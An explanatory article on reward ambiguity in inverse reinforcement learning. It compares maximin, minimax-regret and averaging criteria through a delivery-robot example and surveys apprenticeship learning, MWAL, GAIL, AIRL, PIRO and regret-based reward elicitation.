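# Training a policy on several candidate reward functions: PAGAR and other methods for ambiguous rewards

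## Reward ambiguity and the ways to judge a policy on several rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A reward function sets the reward for each step, so it largely determines what the program learns to do. The reward is easy to write down for chess but not for driving a car or tidying a room, so engineers often infer it from indirect evidence, such as recordings of a person doing the task or a person's judgments about which of two attempts went better.

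Many different reward functions usually fit such evidence equally well. Most methods pick one and train on it, and if it is wrong, the trained program can fail badly at the job. A smaller group of methods keeps a set of candidate rewards and trains one program to do well under all of them. One of these is PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), which Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li of Boston University introduced in 2023. It builds on earlier work in game theory and robust planning, and similar methods have recently appeared in language model training.

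### Policies, utility and inverse reinforcement learning

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. The utility U_r(π) is the expected total discounted reward of π under r. A policy is optimal for r if no other policy has a higher utility under r.

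Utility has another form that turns out to be very useful. Count how often π visits each state-action pair, weighting a visit at time t by γ^t, and call the result the occupancy measure, ρ_π(s, a). Then

U_r(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work with the same formula for tasks of fixed length. The policy and the environment determine ρ_π, and the reward enters only as a list of prices. Utility is therefore linear in the reward: double every price and the utility doubles, add two price lists and the utilities add. It is linear in the occupancy measure too. If an agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, its expected utility is the average of theirs, whichever reward does the scoring.

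Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour, assumes that the demonstrator was doing well by some reward, and looks for that reward.

### Why the evidence leaves the reward open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. For example, a reward that is the same for every action in every state makes all policies optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that rescaling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and that the demonstrator may never reach a situation where two quite different rewards would lead to different actions. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. They presented this as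 a heuristic. The data give no evidence that this reward is the true one.

One might hope to learn more from a demonstrator who sometimes takes inferior actions, because the frequencies reveal how much worse those actions are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied such a demonstrator, who maximises reward plus a bonus of weight λ for randomness, and supposed that the observer knows the resulting policy π exactly. Choose any function v that attaches a number to each state. They prove that π is the best policy, in this randomised sense, for the reward

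r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Unlimited demonstrations reveal π and the workings of the environment, and they reveal nothing about v. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, and n remain free.

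The freedom in v is an instance of potential shaping, which assigns a potential Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step. In the discounted sum along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's utility changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out, for several kinds of evidence, exactly which changes to a reward would leave unlimited data the same. For the usual kinds of noisy demonstrator, these changes are shaping and any redistribution of reward among possible next states that preserves the expected value. An optimal demonstrator leaves the reward much more ambiguous, because any change that keeps the same actions optimal leaves the data the same. Evidence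 can also come from a person who compares whole trajectories. If the person errs more often on close calls, which is the standard assumption behind the reward models that language-model developers train, unlimited comparisons fix the scale of the reward, since the error rates show how large the differences are. If the person never errs, the comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories, and the scale remains unknown. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the basic result for noisy demonstrators to continuous states and actions. In a fixed environment, the data identify the reward only up to shaping and changes at state-action pairs that the demonstrator has zero probability of visiting.

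Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies, the learner can adopt any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence meet this condition as long as the environment stays the same, though error-free comparisons are a notable exception. But the finding assumes unlimited data from a demonstrator who behaves exactly as modeled. For optimal demonstrators, it also assumes that they take each optimal action some of the time, which rules out the constant reward.

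Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits perfectly in the training environment can have any expected value wherever the dynamics have changed. But a second environment can help resolve the ambiguity if the learner also observes the demonstrator there. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, are enough to recover it up to a constant.

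Otherwise, evidence rules out some rewards but leaves more than one. Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint and keep the rewards that satisfy every constraint. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds such a set from several imperfect demonstrators, given a bound on how far each one falls short of optimal. The remaining rewards form the candidate reward set, R.

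### Ambiguity and misalignment

Evidence is ambiguous when several rewards fit it, whereas misalignment is a fault in a particular reward, which scores policies that fail at the task above policies that succeed. Ambiguity can be harmless, as with a reward and its double, which rank policies identically. A learner can also be confidently wrong when there is little ambiguity. For example, if a commuter takes a long route out of habit and the learner assumes every choice is optimal, more data will only strengthen its conclusion that the long route has some special value.

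*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) lists false assumptions about the demonstrator alongside ambiguity as causes of misalignment. The later version, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024), adds scarce demonstrations and differences between the demonstrator's environment and the learner's. It calls a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. Restricting R to the best-fitting rewards deals with ambiguity, but if a false assumption has skewed the fit, all of them may be misaligned. R must then also include rewards that fit less well if it is to contain a task-aligned one.

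### Three criteria and one example

Lazzati and Metelli observe that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treat it as true. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) calls this "as-if optimization". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that he knows of no argument in the philosophy of science that choosing one hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions. He sets out criteria that consider every hypothesis not ruled out. The versions below treat policies as the options and rewards as the hypotheses.

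- Average: give each reward a weight w(r), with the weights summing to one, and choose the π that maximises Σ w(r) U_r(π).
- Maximin value: choose the π that maximises the lowest U_r(π) over r in R.
- Minimax regret: choose the π that minimises the largest regret over r in R, where the regret of π under r is max U_r(π′) − U_r(π), the maximum being over all policies π′.

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot learns from demonstrations in an empty building. Two reward functions fit the demonstrations, r1, which rewards speed, and r2, which rewards leaving people undisturbed. In a busy building, the two rewards conflict. Behaviour A rushes, behaviour C creeps along, and behaviour B is in between.

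| Behaviour | Utility under r1 | Utility under r2 | Average | Lowest utility | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

With equal weights, A has the best average. C has the best worst case, a utility of 4, and B has the smallest maximum regret, also 4. C, the maximin choice, is the worst of the three by regret. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) also gives a payoff table in which the act that maximin ranks first comes last by minimax regret. The two criteria must agree when the best achievable utility is the same under every reward, because regret is then a constant minus utility. Here the best achievable utility is 12 under one reward and 5 under the other, and C gives up 8 units of speed to guard against the reward under which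 no policy can get more than 5.

The argument for each criterion depends on what the decision maker knows. Averaging requires weights, and someone with defensible probabilities over the rewards should use them. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because their setting provides no distribution, only the knowledge that the true reward is in the set. Slides from cemmap, an econometrics research centre in London, quote the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 complaint that the rule of guarding against the worst outcome is "ultra-pessimistic". Savage exempted minimax regret, another worst-case criterion, from this criticism.

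Randomizing lowers the worst-case regret. If the robot chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, its regret is 4(1 − p) under r1 and 2 + 3p under r2. These are equal at p = 2/7, where the worst-case regret is 20/7, or about 2.86, compared with 4 for B alone. Including C cannot lower it further. Randomizing also raises the reward that the maximin choice guarantees, to 14/3, but the robot still chooses C five times in six and B otherwise.

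### Why a fixed mixture of rewards is only one reward

A tempting shortcut is to blend the candidate rewards in fixed proportions and train on the blend. Linearity shows how little this buys. For any fixed weights,

w1 · U_r1(π) + w2 · U_r2(π) = U_r̄(π), where r̄ = w1 · r1 + w2 · r2.

Training on the blend is ordinary reinforcement learning on the single reward r̄, however many rewards it combines. Drawing one of the rewards at random for each episode, without including the choice as an input to the policy, gives the same expected objective. Minimizing average regret is also equivalent to maximizing average utility, because each regret is a constant minus a utility and the constants do not depend on π.

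In the example, the best behaviour under a blend depends on the weight given to r1. It is C below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 3/7, and A above 3/7. A fixed blend can therefore lead to B, but only if the weight falls in a range less than a tenth wide, which equal weights miss. Finding that range requires knowing the regrets, which the blend was meant to avoid. No blend singles out the better, randomized answer. At the least favourable weights, 3/7 and 4/7, A and B both score 36/7 and C scores 32/7. Every combination of A and B is then optimal, from the robust one with regret 20/7 to pure A with regret 5, and the blend gives no reason to prefer one over another.

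The gain comes from letting the weights depend on the policy. If the robot uses A more than 2/7 of the time, its regret is larger under r2, so an adversary that looks for the largest regret shifts weight to r2. If it uses A less, the weight moves to r1. Zhou and Li prove that minimax regret over any set of rewards has an equivalent form with such policy-dependent weights. In the core of the proof, r* is the reward on which π has its largest regret, and c is the average utility of π over a baseline distribution of rewards, which they construct so that c is the same for every policy worth considering. They put weight w = Regret(π, r*) / (c − U_r*(π)) on r* and 1 − w on the baseline. The weighted utility is then c − Regret(π, r*), so maximising it minimises the largest regret. These weights can be negative or exceed one, so they are not probabilities.

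Responsive weights are not enough by themselves, though. Suppose the adversary always picks the reward with the largest regret and the robot always picks the best behaviour for that reward. If the robot starts at A, the adversary picks r2, the robot switches to C, the adversary switches to r1, and the robot returns to A without ever trying B. If each side instead responds to the other's average play so far, the averages converge on the 2/7 and 5/7 solution. An algorithm for minimax regret therefore has to move gradually or keep some memory of earlier rewards.

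### Sensitivity to shift, scale and the available options

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began the practice of comparing such criteria by the axioms they obey. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) include an axiom called bonus invariance, which requires that adding a constant to every payoff under one hypothesis not change the choice, because every option receives the same bonus. Maximin violates this axiom. If every utility under r2 rises by 100, the lowest utilities of A, B and C become 12, 8 and 4, and the maximin choice changes from C to A. The regrets do not change, because the best achievable utility under r2 also rises by 100, so minimax regret still chooses B. Equal-weight averaging also keeps its choice.

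This is a serious objection to maximin for inferred rewards, more serious than in most applications of decision theory. Potential shaping produces this kind of shift, and even unlimited demonstrations cannot identify the shaping. The maximin choice can therefore depend on a number that the data do not determine. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe the underlying objection that the maximin choice is determined by the hypothesis with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. After the shift, every utility under r1 is below every utility under r2, so r2 has no influence on the choice.

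The policy chosen by regret depends on the relative scale of the rewards. Multiplying r2 by 10 changes the utilities to (12, 0), (8, 30) and (4, 50). The largest regrets are then 50, 20 and 8, so the choice moves from B to C. Maximin and the equal-weight average also change their choices, to B and C respectively. Multiplying both rewards by 10 would change none of these choices. Noisy choices by a demonstrator determine the relative scale if the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is, but optimal demonstrations and error-free comparisons do not. If R contained r2 and all its positive multiples, any policy with some regret under r2 would have unlimited regret, and r2 alone would determine the result. A method that uses regret therefore has to bound or normalise its rewards, as Lazzati and Metelli do by restricting them to values between 0 and 1. The choice of normalisation affects how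 much each candidate matters.

Adding a behaviour that nobody would choose can also change which of the others minimises the largest regret. Suppose the robot has a fourth behaviour D, with utility 0 under r1 and 12 under r2. D's largest regret is 12, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best achievable utility under r2 from 5 to 12, and the largest regrets of A, B and C become 12, 9 and 8. The choice therefore moves from B to C. TU Delft's slides count this against Savage's criterion and favour the equal-weight average for that reason. The objection has practical relevance in reinforcement learning because a policy's regret depends on which other policies the learner can represent and find.

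The average is sensitive to duplicates. If r2 appears three times in the set, equal weights then favour C over A. Duplicates do not change a maximum or a minimum. Since reward learning tends to produce many near-equivalent candidates, weighting every candidate equally is hard to defend.

### A reward and its negative

None of the criteria picks out a useful policy when the set of candidate rewards is too large. Suppose R contains both r and −r. Let M be the highest utility any policy reaches under r, and m the lowest. A policy whose utility under r is U has regret M − U under r and U − m under −r. These regrets always add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of M − m. The minimax-regret policy therefore has a utility halfway between M and m, and optimizes neither reward. If the candidates are r1 and its negative, B is a minimax-regret policy, because its utility of 8 is midway between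 12 and 4 and its regret is 4 under both. Maximin doesn't help either, because the lower of U and −U is never above zero.

The set of all reward functions consists of such pairs, so no policy can do well on all of it, which Zhou and Li give as a reason to keep the set small. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for a given purpose. When the purpose is to choose a policy, this loss is the minimax regret, which is 20/7 in the robot's case and (M − m)/2 for a reward and its negative. If the loss is too high, they advise collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. Manski describes the list of possibilities in decision theory as one of "known unknowns", and the loss is meaningful only if the true reward is on that list.

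## Imitation as a game against the worst reward

Regret compares a policy with the best policy for each reward. A learner with expert demonstrations can instead look for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward. Like regret, this comparison is unaffected by adding a constant to every utility under one reward, because the expert's utility rises or falls by the same amount. How much the learner can achieve depends on which rewards the adversary can choose. If the set of rewards is small, the learner can sometimes guarantee that it does better than the expert, but if the set contains every reward function, it can only copy the expert.

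### Matching the expert's feature totals

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a car, the features might record which lane it is in and whether it has hit anything. The feature totals of a policy π, written μ(π), are the expected discounted sums of each feature along its path. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's utility is w · μ(π). If the policy's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two utilities differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length one or less. The learner can therefore perform about as well as the expert without finding w.

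Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round it finds the weights that maximize the expert's lead over the best policy in the collection, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the largest lead is at most ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then has totals within ε of the expert's. The number of rounds is at most of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on AI alignment, treats the weights as a linear classifier for distinguishing the learner from the expert.

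Because the guarantee keeps the policy close to the expert under every reward, a policy that imitates a bad expert will be nearly as bad. Abbeel and Ng showed this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including an aggressive one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five. For the aggressive style, the learner's collision total was 0.13, compared with 0.12 for the human driver.

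### A learner that can beat the expert

In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, kept the features and changed the set of weights. Their weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the designer has to know, for each feature, that more of it is better. The learner then maximises its smallest advantage over the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

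Here μ_E is the expert's feature totals, and ψ is a mixed policy, which draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it throughout.

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of the learner's leads on the separate features. An adversary minimizes it by putting all the weight on the feature where the lead is smallest. Suppose the expert's totals are (0.5, 0.5) and another policy reaches (0.7, 0.6). That policy's overall lead is 0.2w₁ + 0.1w₂, which is at least 0.1 whatever the true weights are, so the learner can beat the expert without learning them.

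By the minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the adversary commits to its weights first and the learner then picks the best policy for them. The learner's advantage over the expert is then the expert's regret under those weights, so v* is the expert's smallest regret over the candidate rewards. It can't be negative, and it is positive only if the expert is suboptimal under every candidate. The usual assumption of IRL, that the expert is optimal for some reward in the set, therefore rules out any guaranteed gain over the expert.

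Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), works as follows.

1. Give each feature i a score W(i) = 1, choose a number of rounds T, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).
2. Divide the scores by their sum to get the weights w.
3. Find an optimal policy for the reward w · φ.
4. Compute that policy's feature totals μ, and rescale its lead on each feature to lie between 0 and 1: G(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4.
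5. Multiply W(i) by β^G(i). Since β is below 1, this cuts the score most where the policy is furthest ahead. Go back to step 2.
6. After T rounds, return the mixture that picks each of the T policies with equal probability.

The weights change slowly. With two features and T = 100, suppose the first policy, after multiplication by 1 − γ, leads by 0.4 on one feature and trails by 0.2 on the other. The weight on the trailing feature rises from 0.500 to 0.504. An adversary that immediately put all its weight on the worst feature could make the learner cycle, as happened with the delivery robot. The accumulated scores and the final averaging prevent this.

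With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture's utility is at least the expert's plus v* − ε, provided that

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²),

and that the number of demonstrations is at least 2 ln(2k/δ)/(ε′(1 − γ))². The quantity ε′ is a third of whatever remains of ε after subtracting the approximation errors. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the required number of rounds, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows more than a hundredfold. The constants are large all the same. With three features, no approximation errors and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, the bound calls for about 4,450 rounds, each of them a complete planning problem.

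Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms on a simulated three-lane highway with three features. The collision feature was 0 on contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1. One expert always drove fast and ignored collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

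| Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes from setting μ_E to zero, which turns the objective into the maximin value. On these measures MWAL did exactly as well with no expert as with the bad one, so the improvement came from the designer's assumptions, built into the features, that speed is good and that collisions and grass are bad. The fast expert is optimal for the reward that puts all its weight on speed, so v* is zero and the theorem guarantees only that MWAL does at least as well as the expert, not that it halves collisions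 as it did here.

A learner that beats the expert on every listed feature can still do worse on the true reward if the list is incomplete. Suppose the expert slows down near schools and no feature records schools. A learner that does better than the expert on speed, collisions and staying on the road might still drive past schools at full speed. Syed and Schapire's theorem accounts for this with an error term, the largest gap between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of features. If the designer has left out something important, this term can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing.

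### Weights of either sign

If the designer does not know whether more of a feature is good or bad, the candidate set contains, for each feature, one reward that increases with it and one that decreases with it. The policy with totals (0.7, 0.6) scores 0.2 above the expert if the first feature is good and 0.2 below if it is bad, so its guaranteed gain falls from 0.1 to −0.2.

If a policy earns d more than the expert under a reward r, its lead is −d under −r, and the smaller of the two is never above zero. The expert's lead over itself is zero under every reward, so zero is the best possible guarantee, and a policy achieves it only by matching the expert's total on every feature. A reward and its negative therefore lead to a policy that matches the expert, however good or bad the expert is, whereas under minimax regret they led to a policy midway between the best and the worst.

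Syed and Schapire note that their framework can represent weights of either sign if the designer adds a negated copy of each feature, but that doing so forces v* to zero and makes MWAL mimic the expert. They recommend including both versions of any feature whose sign is in doubt. A single doubtful feature holds the guaranteed gain at zero, though the learner can match the expert on that feature and still improve on the others.

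If the weights can be any vector of length at most one, the learner's worst shortfall equals the straight-line distance between its feature totals and the expert's. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that Abbeel and Ng's method drives this distance towards zero. Feature matching is therefore the same game, except that each weight can be positive or negative.

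Two policies can have the same feature totals and still differ in ways the features don't capture. But if every state-action pair has its own feature, the totals are the occupancy measure. Only one policy has a given occupancy measure, so matching the totals then determines the policy.

### GAIL: a neural network as the reward player

Ho and Ermon let the candidate set include every function of state and action. They proved that if the adversary's choice isn't penalized, IRL followed by reinforcement learning returns a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. A policy's utility is the sum of the rewards for all state-action pairs, each weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. If the learner visits a pair less often than the expert does, the adversary can increase the expert's lead without limit by raising that pair's reward. If the learner visits a pair too often, the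 adversary can do the same by lowering its reward. The adversary can do neither only when the learner visits every pair exactly as often as the expert does.

The resulting policy is robust in the literal sense that its utility equals the expert's under every reward function. It also repeats all the expert's mistakes, because the adversary can always pick a reward under which a given mistake was correct. Nothing in the demonstrations or the candidate set rules out that reward.

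Exact copying is impractical as well. A finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs in a large environment, and exact matching would forbid the learner to visit any of them. Ho and Ermon therefore softened the game. In their method, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), the reward player is a neural network called the discriminator. Its output D(s, a), between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Training adjusts D to increase

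E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where the first average is over the learner's behaviour and the second over the expert's. The policy changes so as to lower the same expression, minus an optional bonus λH(π) for randomness. In effect it receives the reward −log D(s, a). Each round of the algorithm runs the current policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes one policy step of limited size.

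For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E), the learner's share of all visits to a state–action pair. The reward is −log D, so a pair that the learner visits three times as often as the expert earns −log(3/4), or 0.29. Equal visits earn 0.69, and a pair that the expert visits three times as often earns 1.39. This pushes the policy towards pairs it visits less often than the expert does. At the best D, the discriminator's objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates this equivalence for an unrestricted set of rewards, and adds that in practice the sets of rewards and policies are limited to what the models can express.

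The classifier is not essential. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) trained a reward network directly on the difference between the learner's utility and the expert's, and got results comparable to GAIL's in simulated control tasks. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) describe feature matching, MWAL and GAIL as versions of one repeated game between a policy player and a player who sets costs. They prove that the average of the policies approaches a solution if each player does nearly as well over time as its best fixed choice would have done. The methods differ in the distance from the expert that they minimise, and this distance determines the rewards available to the adversary.

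Ho and Ermon regarded the narrow reward classes of the earlier methods as a defect, because a learner may fail to imitate an expert whose behaviour no reward in the class explains. They are right if the goal is to copy the expert faithfully, but a narrow class also kept MWAL's driver from repeating the bad expert's crashes.

The GAIL experiments measured how close each policy came to the expert's score. On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, never got above 60%. The paper also trained neural-network policies against the Abbeel–Ng and Syed–Schapire reward classes, whose rewards were still weighted sums of features. On a four-legged "Ant" robot, the policies trained against either class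 did worse than random actions. These results made GAIL the standard method of its time, though it has done less well in later comparisons.

### Reading a reward from the discriminator

If GAIL succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and every action earns the same reward. Such a reward is useless for training a new policy. Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, gives the discriminator a structure that leaves something to read. The log-odds that a pair came from the expert are

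g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s) − log π(a|s),

where g and h are learned functions and s′ is the next state. After training, g serves as the reward, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. When learner and expert are indistinguishable the log-odds are zero, and g is then just one of the many rewards that Cao and colleagues derived for a noisy demonstrator, with λ = 1 and h in the place of v.

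A third method, Variational Adversarial Imitation Learning (VAIL), gets its reward from the discriminator, as GAIL does. It limits how much information the discriminator receives about each input, so that the discriminator does not rely on trivial details to tell the learner from the expert.

### Instability and proposed remedies

In all these neural versions, the reward changes while the policy is training on it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that, as a result, AIRL's alternating updates may never converge, may collapse onto a narrow range of behaviour, or may settle at a poor solution. MWAL avoids these failures by solving each planning problem almost exactly and returning the average of all its policies. GAIL updates its policy in small steps and keeps only the latest one, so MWAL's guarantee does not apply to it.

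Training can go wrong when the discriminator lags behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the adversarial approach to language models, warns that a single discriminator update per policy step leaves the reward noisy and open to reward hacking. To counter this, it updates the discriminator several times per step, limits the size of each reward, and trains on stored earlier outputs alongside new ones. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also mixes old and new outputs, because a discriminator that sees only recent ones stops recognising earlier faults and the policy can return to them. It also trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps. *FAIL* (2026), on image generation, uses a similar warm-up and adds expert examples to the policy's own training batches. Storing old outputs partly serves the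 same purpose as averaging in MWAL.

But stable training does not guarantee good behaviour, because a learner can satisfy every reward that a weak discriminator can represent and still fail at the task. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game played with a magnetic peg and a ball, GAIL trained smoothly but played badly. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of pure guessing, and its accuracy was 55–60%. In theory, these numbers mean that the learner has nearly matched the expert, but a probe of the discriminator showed that its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Experts do stay near the ball, but that is only a small part of how they play. The discriminator received single frames with no motion history, so it could not detect many of the differences between good and bad play.

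Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace part of the instability to the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward. Let x be the logarithm of ρ_E/ρ_π. GAIL's reward is log(1 + e^x), which is always positive. AIRL's is x itself, which is negative wherever the learner visits more often than the expert. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is why AIRL did poorly on simple arcade games, where an agent can escape negative rewards by ending the episode early. They had a language model propose and recombine formulas, tested 200 of them on one game, and arrived at

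0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1).

This reward stays between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for behaviour far from the expert's. At x = −2, where the learner visits a pair about seven times as often as the expert, it is 0.002, against 0.13 for GAIL. On the game used for the search, the new formula raised normalised scores by 12.5% over GAIL's. Across three arcade games, it beat GAIL under three of five ways of regularising the discriminator, once by a wide margin (0.80 to 0.32). With no regularisation, GAIL was slightly ahead, 0.85 to 0.80. The formula seems to be a useful improvement, but it has no convergence theory and still needs tuning.

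A more radical remedy is to give up the adversarial game. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, adjust the reward to make the demonstrations more likely under the policy it induces, and penalise large changes to it. They prove that this likelihood never falls between updates if the learner finds the exact optimal policy each time. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, does not meet that condition. It also uses a penalty that adapts during training, because the one in the proof would make the updates far too small.

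Given a single expert trajectory per task, PIRO scored 5,967 on Ant, compared with 5,926 for the expert, 997 for GAIL and 991 for AIRL. GAIL scored higher on a one-legged hopping task, 3,536 to 3,362, and its iterations took 3–14 seconds, compared with 96–178 for PIRO. ML-IRL, an older non-adversarial method, reached 5,383 on Ant, so most of the gap to GAIL there does not depend on the new penalty. GAIL's Ant score is 17% of the expert's, far below the 70% that Ho and Ermon usually saw. The tasks and data differ somewhat, but a gap this large suggests that GAIL's results depend heavily on the implementation.

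Unstable training is a bigger problem in real applications than on benchmarks, where researchers can watch the true score and stop training at a good moment. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), which studies robots that learn from visual demonstrations, points out that in applications a reward or success rate to watch may be hard or impossible to obtain. PIRO's steadier updates would help there. But PIRO ends with one reward and a policy trained on it, so if several rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, nothing ensures that the policy does well under the others.

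## Planning when the reward is only partly known

GAIL and related methods guard against every reward their discriminator can represent, without listing them. Other methods define the set of candidate rewards explicitly. A user's answers can bound the set, a designer's rough reward can serve as evidence about what belongs in it, and ranked demonstrations can give each candidate a probability. In small problems, a planner can then compute the most robust policy exactly and find the most useful question to ask the user.

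### Exact minimax regret

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) starts with a user who cannot state exact rewards but can give limits, for example that finishing a job is worth between 2 and 5 units. These limits, and any other linear constraints, define a region of possible reward functions. The aim is to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that region.

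The problem is easiest when R is a finite list of rewards r_1, …, r_N. Ordinary planning gives V_i, the best achievable utility under each reward r_i. The minimax-regret policy then comes from the following problem:

minimise δ, subject to V_i − Σ ρ(s, a) · r_i(s, a) ≤ δ for every i,

where ρ can be any occupancy measure that the environment allows. An allowed ρ is never negative, and its discounted visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from other states. The objective and all the constraints are linear in ρ and δ, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the policy, which is often randomised. Each extra candidate costs one more planning problem and one more constraint.

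A region contains infinitely many rewards, so planning over it would require infinitely many constraints. Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which adds a reward only when the current solution violates its constraint.

1. Start with a short list of rewards.
2. Solve the linear programme for that list, which gives a policy and a value δ.
3. Search the whole region for the reward on which this policy has the most regret.
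4. If that regret is equal to δ, stop. Otherwise add the reward to the list and go back to step 2.

For the delivery robot, suppose R contains r1, r2 and every blend of the two, and the list starts with r1 alone. The programme returns A, with δ = 0. The search then finds r2, on which A has a regret of 5. With both rewards on the list, the programme returns the mixture of 2/7 A and 5/7 B, with δ = 20/7. No reward in R gives this mixture a regret above 20/7, so the procedure stops. Because r1 stays on the list, the robot doesn't cycle between A and C as it did when the adversary kept only its latest choice.

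Stopping early still gives bounds on the true minimax regret. The value δ is a lower bound, because the adversary can use only the listed rewards, and the regret found in step 3 is an upper bound. In tests on random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly in the first few rounds.

### Where the computation becomes hard

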